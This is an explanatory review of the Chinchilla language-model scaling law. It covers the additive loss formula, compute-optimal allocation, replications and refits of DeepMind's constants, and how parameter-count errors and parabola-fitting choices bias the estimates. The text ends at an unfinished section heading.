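# Robustness of the Chinchilla loss decomposition across datasets, architectures and training recipes

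## The formula and what it means for it to hold

A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. A scaling law is a formula that uses the size of the network and the amount of training text to forecast how accurate those predictions will be. The best-known one is the Chinchilla law, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company DeepMind. It is named after the model that the team built to test their conclusions. The law splits a model's prediction error into a constant, a part that shrinks as the model grows and a part that shrinks as the training data grows.

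Developers use such formulas because large training runs cost too much to repeat. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that a researcher can fit the formula to many small, cheap runs and forecast the result of a far larger one before paying for it. This only works if the formula still holds where the researcher applies it, and people use "holds" for several claims, some much stronger than others.

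### Loss, size and data

Before training, developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over many tokens of text held out from training. It is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about e^−2, or 14%.

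The measure is old, but frontier developers still use it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and so carries the same information, and should build shared safety standards on it. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, published the figures for 13 of its models alongside the proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that, based on those figures, loss on a fixed held-out dataset has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

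A scaling law gives the loss as a function of N, the number of parameters (the numbers in the network that training adjusts), and D, the number of training tokens. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the factor of six by counting about 2N operations to run a token through the network and about 4N more to compute the corrections to the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues counted operations more exactly for six model sizes and got 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND.

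The last ingredient is the power law, c/x^p, which falls by the same proportion every time x doubles, whether from one million to two million or from one trillion to two trillion. With p = 0.5, each doubling reduces the quantity by 29%. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line. If the curve flattens out towards a constant other than zero, one must subtract that constant to get a straight line, and finding the right constant is a good part of the difficulty in this field.

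### The five constants

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because text is not perfectly predictable, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the size term, the penalty for having only N parameters. B/D^β is the data term, the penalty for training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks, while A and B set its scale and convert parameters and tokens into nats. This is called the additive form because the two penalties are added together. It also assumes that each token is used only once in training.

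The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by 18%. Halving the size term takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, while halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens.

Chinchilla itself has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. For the data, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, which makes the data term 0.163. The total is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats. Some 87% of that is floor, which no amount of scaling would remove, and two thirds of the remainder comes from the data term. (These figures show how the formula works and are poor forecasts: Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla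 Scaling*, found that the published constants fail to fit the study's own runs.)

### How the Chinchilla study estimated it

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their abstract gives 70 million parameters as the smallest size, but their full list runs from 44 million to 16.2 billion. They matched the schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) to the length of each run. They used a smoothed training loss, reasoning that it is an unbiased estimate of held-out loss as long as no text is repeated during training.

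"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates in three ways how to split a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens.

- Approach 1 took a family of model sizes and trained each one four times, with training lengths spanning a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute the team picked out the model with the lowest loss, then fitted power laws to the sizes and token counts of the winners.
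- Approach 2 fixed nine compute budgets and, for each, trained models of many sizes, giving every model just enough tokens to use up the budget. Plotting loss against model size gives an equal-compute curve with a valley in it, and the team fitted a parabola to each curve to find the bottom, then a power law through the nine best sizes.
- Approach 3 pooled the final losses from the other two and fitted all five constants of the formula at once. The best split then follows from the constants by algebra.

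Only Approach 3 uses the additive form. Approaches 1 and 2 estimate the best split directly from the runs, which is enough for many users. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations that have used Approach 2, the parabola method.

All three approaches gave nearly the same recommendation, that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The best N grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, and the best D as compute to the power 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. The team then trained Chinchilla with the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task they measured. That budget was almost 200 times the largest one in the Approach 2 sweep, so the comparison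 tested extrapolation, but it included only two large runs, as the team acknowledged.

### The coupled form of 2020

Before Chinchilla, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) had already used the same additive form, with a floor, a size term and a data term, for image classifiers and small language models. When fitted to models with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, the formula predicted the larger runs with average errors under 5%.

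Kaplan and colleagues chose a different shape a few months later:

L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D.

In this formula, the exponent applies to the sum of the size term and the data term, and there is no floor. The team accepted that text has some irreducible entropy but saw no sign that their models were getting near it. Their exponents (α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103) are much smaller than Chinchilla's 0.34 and 0.28, but the two sets are not comparable, because theirs describe how the whole loss declines and Chinchilla's describe only the part above the floor.

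The outer exponent makes the benefit of more parameters depend on the amount of data. With Kaplan and colleagues' fitted constants, growing a model from 500 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.03 nats if there are 1 billion training tokens and by 0.11 if there are 20 billion. The Chinchilla formula gives a reduction of 0.094 for any amount of data. The dependence is intuitively plausible, since extra capacity helps little when there is almost nothing to learn from, but intuition does not establish how large the effect is or whether it matters at the scales where people train.

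D has a slightly different meaning in each formula. In the coupled fit, it is the size of a fixed dataset, on which Kaplan and colleagues trained each model until its test loss stopped improving. In the Chinchilla formula, it is the number of tokens processed, each of them once. Kaplan and colleagues also did not use the coupled form to divide up compute. They used a separate formula, the sum of a model-size term and a term that shrinks with the number of training steps, which roughly reproduced their finding that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Tokens processed equal steps times batch size, so this second formula is arguably closer to Chinchilla's. The popular explanation that the 2020 law recommended bigger models because it was coupled therefore conflates the coupled fit with the compute analysis. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to Kaplan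 and colleagues' use of one schedule length for every run, which makes short runs look worse than they need to.

### Splitting a compute budget

The compute-optimal split is the pair of N and D that gives the lowest loss for a fixed C = 6ND. Replace D by C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.

As N grows the size term falls and the data term rises. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives

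αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The left side is the rate at which loss falls per proportional increase in parameters, and the right side is the same for tokens. At the best split, then, a 1% increase in either one is worth the same. Solving for N and D:

N_opt = G(C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^b,

with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β).

The allocation exponents a and b always sum to 1, and each has the other variable's exponent in its numerator. If the data term shrinks quickly (large β), extra compute should go mostly into parameters, because a modest number of additional tokens is enough to reduce the data term as fast as the parameter term. If α equals β, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, and the tokens-per-parameter ratio D/N stays constant. The published constants give a = 0.45 and b = 0.55, so the best ratio rises by about 25% with each tenfold increase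 in compute.

Three ways of spending roughly Gopher's budget, run through the published constants, show what the formula does with this trade-off:

| Split | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
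| Formula's optimum | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 0.108 | 0.132 | 1.93 |

By its own formula, Chinchilla, the most famous "compute-optimal" model, is more than twice the optimal size. Hoffmann and colleagues knew that Approach 3 favoured smaller models. Using constants with more decimal places, it gave them 40 billion parameters for this budget, and they chose 70 billion from a range of 40 to 70 billion for reasons of data supply and efficiency. The formula predicts that the difference raises the loss by less than 0.01 nats. Equal-compute curves are very flat near the minimum, so a developer can miss the best split between parameters and training tokens by a factor of two with almost no increase in loss. This flatness also makes the minimum hard to locate from real runs.

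### Three claims under one formula

The claim that the Chinchilla formula holds can mean three things, and different evidence bears on each. It can mean that loss follows a power law above a floor in each variable taken alone, that the two variables' contributions to the loss add without interacting, or that the constants from one study carry over to another setting.

The power-law claim can be tested by varying N with D fixed, then D with N fixed, and checking each time whether the loss follows a constant plus a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) ran such sweeps with small transformers on web text and artificial sequences, and compared power-law fits with exponential ones. For data, the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller in every case. For model size, it was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. This is decent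 evidence for the general shape, but an exponential is a weak alternative because it flattens out much too fast, and the result does not rule out other slowly falling curves. The paper also shows that leaving out the constant can make the fitted exponent less than half as large as it should be.

In a sweep like this, the fitted constants are specific to the slice. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the curve in N levels off at the sum of the true floor and the data term, which is 1.69 + 0.163 = 1.85 with the published constants, so a researcher with only that slice could not separate the two terms. The power-law claim also allows the other constants to differ between slices. Barkeshli and colleagues let all of them vary, and argue that the two-variable additive formula often fits significantly worse than other methods.

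Additivity means that the coefficient and exponent of each term do not depend on the other variable. If the two terms add, the loss curves in N for different amounts of data are all the same curve, shifted up or down. Additivity entered the literature as a simplification by Rosenfeld and colleagues, who first wrote a general form in which the coefficients and exponents could vary, then made them constant. They said they did not claim to have found the true dependency.

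Four runs are enough for a crude test of whether the loss is additive in parameter count N and training tokens D. A small and a large model are each trained on a small and a large amount of data. If the loss is additive, the large model's advantage is the same for both amounts of data. If the advantage differs by more than the noise between repeated runs, N and D interact. In the continuous case, the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero for any sum of a function of N and a function of D, so the test does not assume power laws. It does need runs with far too many or far too few tokens per parameter, because additive and coupled formulas fitted to the same data give similar predictions near the compute-optimal ratio and diverge away from it.

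Allocation exponents cannot do this job, though people sometimes read them that way. Suppose the true law is

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k,

where k is a coupling exponent and k = 1 gives back the additive form. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, propose this law and find that it predicts losses better than the additive one on most of their data. For any positive k, raising the bracket to a power leaves the location of its minimum alone: whichever N makes the bracket smallest at fixed compute also makes the loss smallest. The derivation above goes through line by line and ends in the same a = β/(α+β). In fact any increasing function wrapped around the sum would do the same.

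Approaches 1 and 2 therefore provide no evidence about whether size and data interact, and neither does their agreement with Approach 3. An allocation exponent of 0.50 implies that α and β are equal, but it does not determine k or whether α and β are both 0.3 or both 0.7. Chinchilla outperforming Gopher is not evidence either, because a coupled law with suitable constants would have recommended the same model. Two laws with the same formula for a can still disagree on the split, because fitting k along with the other constants changes the fitted values of A, B, α and β.

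The transfer claim is the most demanding, and it can be tested more or less strictly. The strict version uses the published constants to predict the loss of new runs. There was little reason to expect this to work across studies, because Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that the scale constants in their own law depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning. A looser version refits the formula in the new setting and checks whether the exponents match. Videau and colleagues fitted the additive form to two large grids of runs with the same fitting code and got α = 0.27, β = 0.24 and a floor of 0.45 on one, and α = 0.34, β = 0.31 and a floor of 1.75 on the other. The loosest version compares only a and b. Hoffmann and colleagues did this when they repeated Approach 2 on web text and on computer code and again found roughly equal scaling. Because they compared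 only a and b, their result and the large differences between the fitted constants can both be right. The two additive fits by Videau and colleagues, for example, give a = 0.47 and a = 0.48.

How much a failure to transfer matters depends on what the formula is used for. The best split of compute between parameters and tokens doesn't depend on E, so a loss floor that changes with the dataset doesn't affect a developer choosing that split, but it does make forecasts of the loss itself wrong. A change in A or B shifts the best tokens-per-parameter ratio by the same factor at every compute budget. A change in the exponents is worse, because unless α and β change in proportion, it alters how the ratio grows with compute, and the error increases the further one extrapolates.

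## Replications of the original fit

In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to replicate Approach 3, the Chinchilla study's fit of all five constants at once. They read the results of the original runs off a figure in the Chinchilla paper and refitted the same formula to them, without training any models themselves. This checks the study's statistics but not its experiments, so any fault in DeepMind's runs would also affect the refitted constants.

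### Recovering the runs

The figure shows each run as a dot whose position gives the model's size and training compute, and whose colour gives the final loss. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the figure to a format that stores each dot's coordinates and colour code, then matched these to the axis labels and the colour scale. This gave them 245 of the study's 400-odd runs. The token counts follow from compute and model size, since compute is about 6ND. The recovered values are slightly imprecise. The colour scale has 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5, so it gives each loss only to about 0.01 nats. The size axis has no tick marks, so they assumed that the centre of each label marks its value.

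Five outlier runs each had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain the outliers and excluded them from the main fit, which used the remaining 240 runs.

The replication followed the original fitting procedure closely. This procedure penalises the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses using the Huber function, which grows with the square of small gaps but only in proportion to large ones, so a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. An optimiser then adjusts the constants step by step to minimise the total penalty. To measure uncertainty, the replication used the bootstrap, refitting the formula 4,000 times, each time to 240 runs drawn at random from the original 240 with repeats allowed. The spread of the results gives a standard error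 for each constant, shown here in brackets.

| Constant | Published, as printed | Published, unrounded | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
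| a = β/(α+β) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

In the main refit, the floor and the data exponent each move by about four standard errors, which is far more than chance would produce. The size term hardly changes. B grows fivefold, yet its standard error is so large that, taken alone, even this could be luck. B and β move together, because a larger exponent needs a larger coefficient to produce the same loss at the token counts where the runs lie. (In their appendix, Besiroglu and colleagues list a = 0.512 for the 245-run fit too, but the α and β beside it give 0.57.)

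### How far the published constants miss

Hoffmann and colleagues' paper prints α and β to two decimals. After releasing a first version of their replication, Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values in comments in the paper's source file. This raised the question of how much of the misfit came from rounding.

Log-likelihood measures how probable the observed losses are under a given set of constants. On the 240 runs, the printed constants score 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the refit 880, so rounding accounts for most of the gap. Rounding has such a large effect because β is an exponent on a very large number. At 100 billion tokens, replacing 0.2849 with 0.28 increases the data term by 13%, or about 0.04 nats, and it raises the predicted loss for every run. The remaining 42-point gap between the unrounded constants and the refit is harder to see on a plot, but the probability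 of a gap that large arising by chance is about 10^−16.

A further test compares the refitted constants with the published ones. If the published constants were the best fit to the full dataset, and the 240 runs were a random sample from it, the two sets should differ only by about the scatter that the bootstrap measures. Under those assumptions, the probability of a gap as large as the actual one is below 10^−48, even with the unrounded values. This is not decisive, because the recovered runs were not a random sample, and constants that were best for all 400-odd runs could in principle fit an unrepresentative 240 badly.

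The published intervals were also suspiciously narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the allocation exponent a between 0.454 and 0.455, which excludes 0.456, the value that their own unrounded α and β imply. Besiroglu and colleagues got a standard error of 0.018 from 240 observations, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times the published width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so the published interval would require 2,500 times as many, or 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

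### Why the optimiser stopped early

Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the Chinchilla paper, then confirmed that the optimiser had stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues had set it to minimise the average penalty per run instead of the sum. An optimiser stops when further steps improve the result by less than a preset threshold. Averaging over some 400 runs made each improvement some 400 times smaller, so the program met its threshold while the constants were still well short of their best values. The same fault explains the narrow intervals. In each bootstrap refit the constants barely moved from their starting values, so thousands of resampled datasets gave almost identical answers.

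The shape of the fitting problem makes such an early stop easy to miss. In a noise-free artificial example, Czech and colleagues measured how sharply the fitting error rises as the constants move away from their true values. The steepest direction was about 350 billion times as sharp as the flattest. The steep directions mostly involved the exponents, and the two flattest lay almost entirely along A and B. An optimiser that gets the exponents roughly right can therefore meet its stopping rule before A and B have settled, and the fit will still look reasonable. This is consistent with the published B, which was a fifth of the refitted value.

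Borgeaud's confirmation matters more than any of the p-values because it removes the main worry about the replication, which was that the discrepancy came from errors in reading the figure or from a skewed subset of runs.

### Back in line with the other approaches

Approaches 1 and 2, which find the best model size directly from the runs, gave a = 0.50 and a = 0.49. Approach 3 originally gave 0.46, with an interval that excluded both of those values. The refit gives 0.51, and its 80% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.54 overlaps with the intervals from Approaches 1 and 2.

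Besiroglu and colleagues report that the published constants recommend about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refitted constants recommend about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The disagreement between the Chinchilla paper's estimation approaches therefore arose because the original fit stopped before it converged, and was not evidence against the additive formula.

The agreement is loose, however. For runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

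The exclusion of five runs also limits what the refit can show about the formula. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the additive form fits badly only on runs with extremely few tokens per parameter, where an interaction between model size and data would be easiest to see. Poor training may well explain the bad fit, as Barkeshli and colleagues suppose, but a refit that excludes these runs can't show whether the cause is poor training or an interaction.

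### The 70-billion-parameter model again

Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the formula to the same 240 runs in 2026 and got E = 1.817, A = 478, α = 0.347, B = 2,144 and β = 0.367, almost the same as Besiroglu and colleagues. The previous section's example was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With Barkeshli's constants, its size term is 478/(70 billion)^α, or about 478/5,840 = 0.082, and its data term is 2,144/(1.4 trillion)^β, or about 2,144/28,800 = 0.074. The table compares this fit with the others.

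| Constants | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, as printed | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 2.01 |

The total changes by 0.03 nats, under 2%, between the first row and the third, but the data term falls by more than half and the floor rises by 0.12. The refitted constants reduce the loss above the floor from 0.25 nats to 0.16, and the data term's share of it from two thirds to slightly less than half. Adding back the five odd runs lowers the data term further, to a quarter of its original value. The size term stays at about 0.08 throughout, so the refits shift loss from the data term to the floor.

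Inside the range of the original runs, the fits predict nearly the same loss. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the unrounded published constants give 2.531 and the 2026 refit gives 2.529, although their floors (E) differ by 0.12. This is possible because each run measures only the total loss, not its separate terms. Over the token counts that DeepMind tried, a slowly falling data term on a low floor produces almost the same curve as a quickly falling one on a high floor, so small changes in the fitting procedure determine which one results. Videau and colleagues report the same difficulty in their own fits, where the other constants shift to offset a change in E and a wide range of solutions fit almost equally well.

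So the total can be stable even when the split is not. The split determines the best use of compute, because at the optimum α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the printed constants give 0.028 for size and 0.046 for data. Extra tokens then look much more valuable than extra parameters, so the formula's optimum is a smaller model with more data. The 2026 constants give 0.028 and 0.027, which nearly balance. The optimum at Chinchilla's budget is then 74 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter, very close to what DeepMind built. The refit brings Approach 3 back into line by lowering the estimated value of extra data while leaving that of extra parameters unchanged.

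Besiroglu and colleagues point out that Approach 3 is the most widely useful of the three methods because it predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data. Developers need such predictions when they train a small model for longer than is compute-optimal to make it cheaper to run. Sardana and colleagues had already used the published constants to work out that trade-off, and Faiz and colleagues had used them to relate a model's loss to its carbon footprint. A widely read essay, "chinchilla's wild implications", used them to illustrate the idea that developers might run out of data, and several of Epoch AI's own studies relied on them too. The correction is sizeable for such work. Doubling Chinchilla's training data lowers the predicted loss by 0.029 nats with the published constants and by 0.017 with the refitted ones.

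### Further refits of the same runs

Several teams have since reused the recovered runs and obtained different constants. Czech and colleagues fitted the additive form to the 217 runs that used less than 10^21 operations and got a floor between 1.83 and 1.91 and a β between 0.41 and 0.46, depending on how the fit penalised errors. Videau and colleagues got a floor of 1.91 and a B of about 13,000. On these numbers, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, with a floor of 1.82 and a β of 0.37, is at the low end for both, and its standard errors of 0.03 and 0.02 understate the real uncertainty. They come from a bootstrap, which measures only the variation from resampling the same runs under one formula and one fitting procedure.

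The formula is also part of the problem, because it allows only one β. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. Other formulas also fit the same runs. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fixed both exponents at one third and still got a good match after dropping the runs with the least data. Videau and colleagues fitted a coupled law with k = 0.77.

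The published constants are the outlier among these refits. No team that ran the optimisation to convergence has reported a loss floor near 1.69 for the additive form with free exponents, or a β near 0.28. For that dataset, it is better to use one of the later sets of constants, and to take all five from the same fit because they compensate for one another.

### How many parameters did the models have?

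All of these refits take the sizes of DeepMind's models as given. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that even those are ambiguous. The Chinchilla paper has a table of 50 models with the parameter count of each, alongside its dimensions: the number of layers, the width and so on. The count should follow from the dimensions. For a standard transformer, the type of network that DeepMind used, it is roughly

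N = V·d + n·(4·d·k·h + 2·d·f).

V is the number of distinct tokens, d the width of the model and n the number of layers. V·d is the size of the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of d numbers. The brackets contain the weights of one layer. Four matrices are for attention, which relates tokens to one another and has h heads of size k, and two are for a feed-forward block of width f.

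This formula's parameter counts differ from the table's for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. The largest gap is for a model with 1.27 billion parameters in the table and 1.07 billion by the formula. Replacing the 4 with a 5 reproduces 44 of the 50 entries and cuts the largest gap to 8.7%, but Schaeffer and colleagues chose the 5 because it fits. N can therefore be taken from the printed counts, the standard formula or the best-fitting formula.

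They ran the replication code of Besiroglu and colleagues with both the printed counts and the standard formula. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The only hint of a difference is that the best ratio falls by 1.25 for every tenfold increase in compute with the printed counts and by 0.57 with the standard formula, but the uncertainty is too wide to make much of this.

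### Four ways to get the parameter counts wrong

Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the standard-formula counts in four ways, refitting each time, to test how wrong the counts could be before the results changed.

Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor c is in effect a change of units. Since A/N^α equals (A·c^α)/(cN)^α, the fit can absorb the error exactly by changing A to A·c^α, which leaves α unchanged. The best tokens-per-parameter ratio is multiplied by roughly 1/c at every budget. If someone counts every model as twice its true size, A rises by about 27% and the recommended ratio roughly halves, but the recommended model is the same physical network.

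Adding a constant is worse, because it bends the power law. Suppose the size term is truly A/N^α, but the recorded count is N + c. Plotted against the recorded count on logarithmic axes, the term no longer has a constant slope. Its slope is

−α·(N + c)/N.

The largest constant error in parameter count that Schaeffer and colleagues tried was 40 million, and the smallest model has 42 million parameters. With that error, the slope on log-log axes is nearly 2α for the smallest model and within 0.3% of α for the largest, which has 15 billion parameters. A power law has a single slope, so the fitted exponent is too large. A negative constant has the opposite effect. Between the two extremes, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and A rose steeply with it because a larger exponent needs a larger coefficient. The fitted floor also absorbed some of the curvature, rising from 1.57 to 1.90.

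Unlike a change of units, this error distorts the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters, which scales as compute to the power (α−β)/(α+β). With β held at 0.366, each tenfold increase in compute raises the ratio by over a third if α is 0.48 and halves it if α is 0.20. The error can realistically arise from whether a researcher counts the embedding table, which also explains part of the disagreement between Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues. The table makes up about 40% of the parameters in the smallest Chinchilla model and about 1% in the largest. Its size grows with the width of the model, so a fixed constant only roughly approximates it, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

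The third distortion stretches or compresses the whole range of sizes by replacing N with μ(N/μ)^s, where μ is the geometric mean of the counts. With s above 1, large models look larger than they are and small ones smaller. A power law remains a power law under this change, but the fitted exponent becomes α/s. The refits followed that rule almost exactly. A stretch with s = 1.1, which overstates the largest model by about 30%, lowers α from 0.35 to 0.32, and the best ratio then falls by about 15% per tenfold increase in compute instead of staying roughly level. With s below 1, the ratio rises with compute.

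Random errors mostly widen the intervals. Schaeffer and colleagues multiplied each count by a random factor, and α and A both drifted down as the factors grew more variable. Noise in an explanatory variable commonly flattens the fitted slope in a regression. The recommended ratio went up, its interval grew about tenfold, and at the highest noise levels the data barely constrained A and α.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla's prescription. This is well supported for the three readings of the parameter counts, because they differ by mostly similar percentages across the models. Such differences are close to a change of units, which algebraically should have little effect. With larger additive errors, the exponent can range from 0.20 to 0.48, so it is not robust to them in any ordinary sense. The conclusion therefore depends on errors of that size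 being unlikely, which they probably are.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested only the fitted constants and the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, on one set of runs. They changed the parameter counts but kept the same losses (recovered from DeepMind's figure), fitting code and additive formula. If model size and the amount of data interact in their effect on loss, each refit would still return five constants and a recommended ratio, with no sign that the formula was wrong.

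## How the choice of runs and fitting method affects the constants

All refits of the Chinchilla runs used the same losses. A team that starts a new study also chooses which models to train, and that choice can change the constants as much as the fitting method does. Two teams that train the same architecture on the same text and fit the same formula can therefore get different constants without either making a mistake.

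### Why a parabola misses the minimum

Approach 2 fits a parabola to each equal-compute curve and takes its minimum as the best model size. Czech and colleagues tested this on noise-free artificial losses computed from the additive formula, so they knew the right answer. Approach 2 recovered it almost exactly when α = β = 0.31, but not with the published Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, even though they had centred the sampled model sizes exactly on the true optimum at every compute budget.

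The reason is that an equal-compute curve is not quite a parabola. Let w = ln(N/N_opt), so that w = 0 at the best model size, and let S and T be the size term and the data term at that point. Moving along the curve, tokens fall as fast as parameters rise, so

L = E + S·e^(−αw) + T·e^(βw).

At the best split, αS = βT. Call this common value m. Expanding the two exponentials gives

L = L_min + (m/2)(α+β)w² + (m/6)(β²−α²)w³ + …

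The w² term is a parabola with its minimum in the right place. The w³ term makes the loss curve steeper on one side of the minimum than the other unless α = β. With the published constants, α is larger than β, so the loss rises faster for models that are too small than for models that are too big. Because a parabola is symmetric, the best-fitting one has its minimum on the gentler side, at slightly too many parameters and too few tokens.

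This error grows in proportion to α − β, and roughly with the square of the sampled range on a logarithmic scale. Using 15 model sizes per curve, Czech and colleagues found that the intercept of the fitted law for the best token count was off by 0.3% when the sizes ran from half to twice the optimum, and by 4.1% when they ran from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. The intercept is a logarithm, and in tokens the wide grid's estimate is about 5% too low. The error is the same at every compute budget, so the fit gets the allocation exponents a and b right but the tokens-per-parameter ratio wrong. On a more asymmetric surface, with α three times β, the wide grid underestimates the best token count by 23%.

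### Sampling in the wrong place

Researchers don't know the optimum before running the experiment, so they have to guess where to centre the sampled sizes. Czech and colleagues simulated bad guesses on the symmetric surface, where the error from unequal exponents is zero. The true loss curve rises more steeply than a parabola on both sides of its minimum, so a parabola fitted mostly to one side puts the minimum too close to the middle of the sampled sizes. If the guess is wrong by the same factor at every budget, only the intercept is wrong. If the guess drifts from the true optimum at the smallest budget to three times the best token count at the largest, the allocation exponents are wrong too, and the error grows with extrapolation.

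Sampling a narrower range reduces the error from unequal exponents but increases the error from off-centre sampling, because fewer runs lie near the true minimum. Changing the width of the grid therefore can't fix both. On the lopsided surface, the two errors together reached almost 35% of the best token count at 10^24 operations. Czech and colleagues also found off-centre sampling, varying from budget to budget, in the published equal-compute curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models. They did not estimate the resulting errors.

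Errors of this size waste little compute. By the expansion above, missing the best model size by w raises the loss by (m/2)(α+β)w². Near the optimum, 1% more compute lowers the loss by 0.01m, so the wasted share of the compute is about (α+β)w²/2. The published exponents add up to 0.62, which means a 5% error wastes less than 0.1% of the compute and a 35% error wastes about 3%.

### The Llama 3 estimate

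Czech and colleagues applied the same comparison to real runs. They read the points of Meta's equal-compute curves off a figure in the Llama 3 paper and fitted them with Approach 2, which reproduced Meta's published exponent of 0.537 for the best token count. They also fitted the additive formula to the same points with Approach 3, and extrapolated both fits to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the training budget of the largest Llama 3 model. At that budget, the best token count from Approach 2 was about 60% higher than the one from Approach 3.

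They estimated that the best split of compute would reach the same loss with 6.5% less than the full budget. That is a waste of $1.4 million, assuming each Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 per hour and runs at half its theoretical speed, with a wide 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. The rule of thumb above gives about 7%, since a 60% error means w = 0.47 and the wasted fraction is 0.31 × 0.47².

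The 6.5% is the gap between two forecasts that nobody tested by training models at that scale, and the calculation assumes that the Approach 3 fit is correct. The parabola's known faults explain little of this gap. When Czech and colleagues generated artificial data from a Llama-like surface, with nearly equal exponents and sampling that drifted to three times the optimum, the waste was only 0.2%, so most of the 6.5% must come from features of Meta's actual runs that the simulation lacks. Dropping the points furthest off-centre and the budgets whose curves hardly bent brought the two methods into near agreement. The same filtering on the recovered Chinchilla runs cut the estimated waste at Chinchilla's own budget from 37.9% to 12.5%.

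The waste may be greater for models that handle more than text, whose exponents tend to differ more. In simulations based on published fits, it was 8.0% for a model of audio and text and 10.1% for a model of several media, at the same compute budget.

### Searching for two constants instead of five

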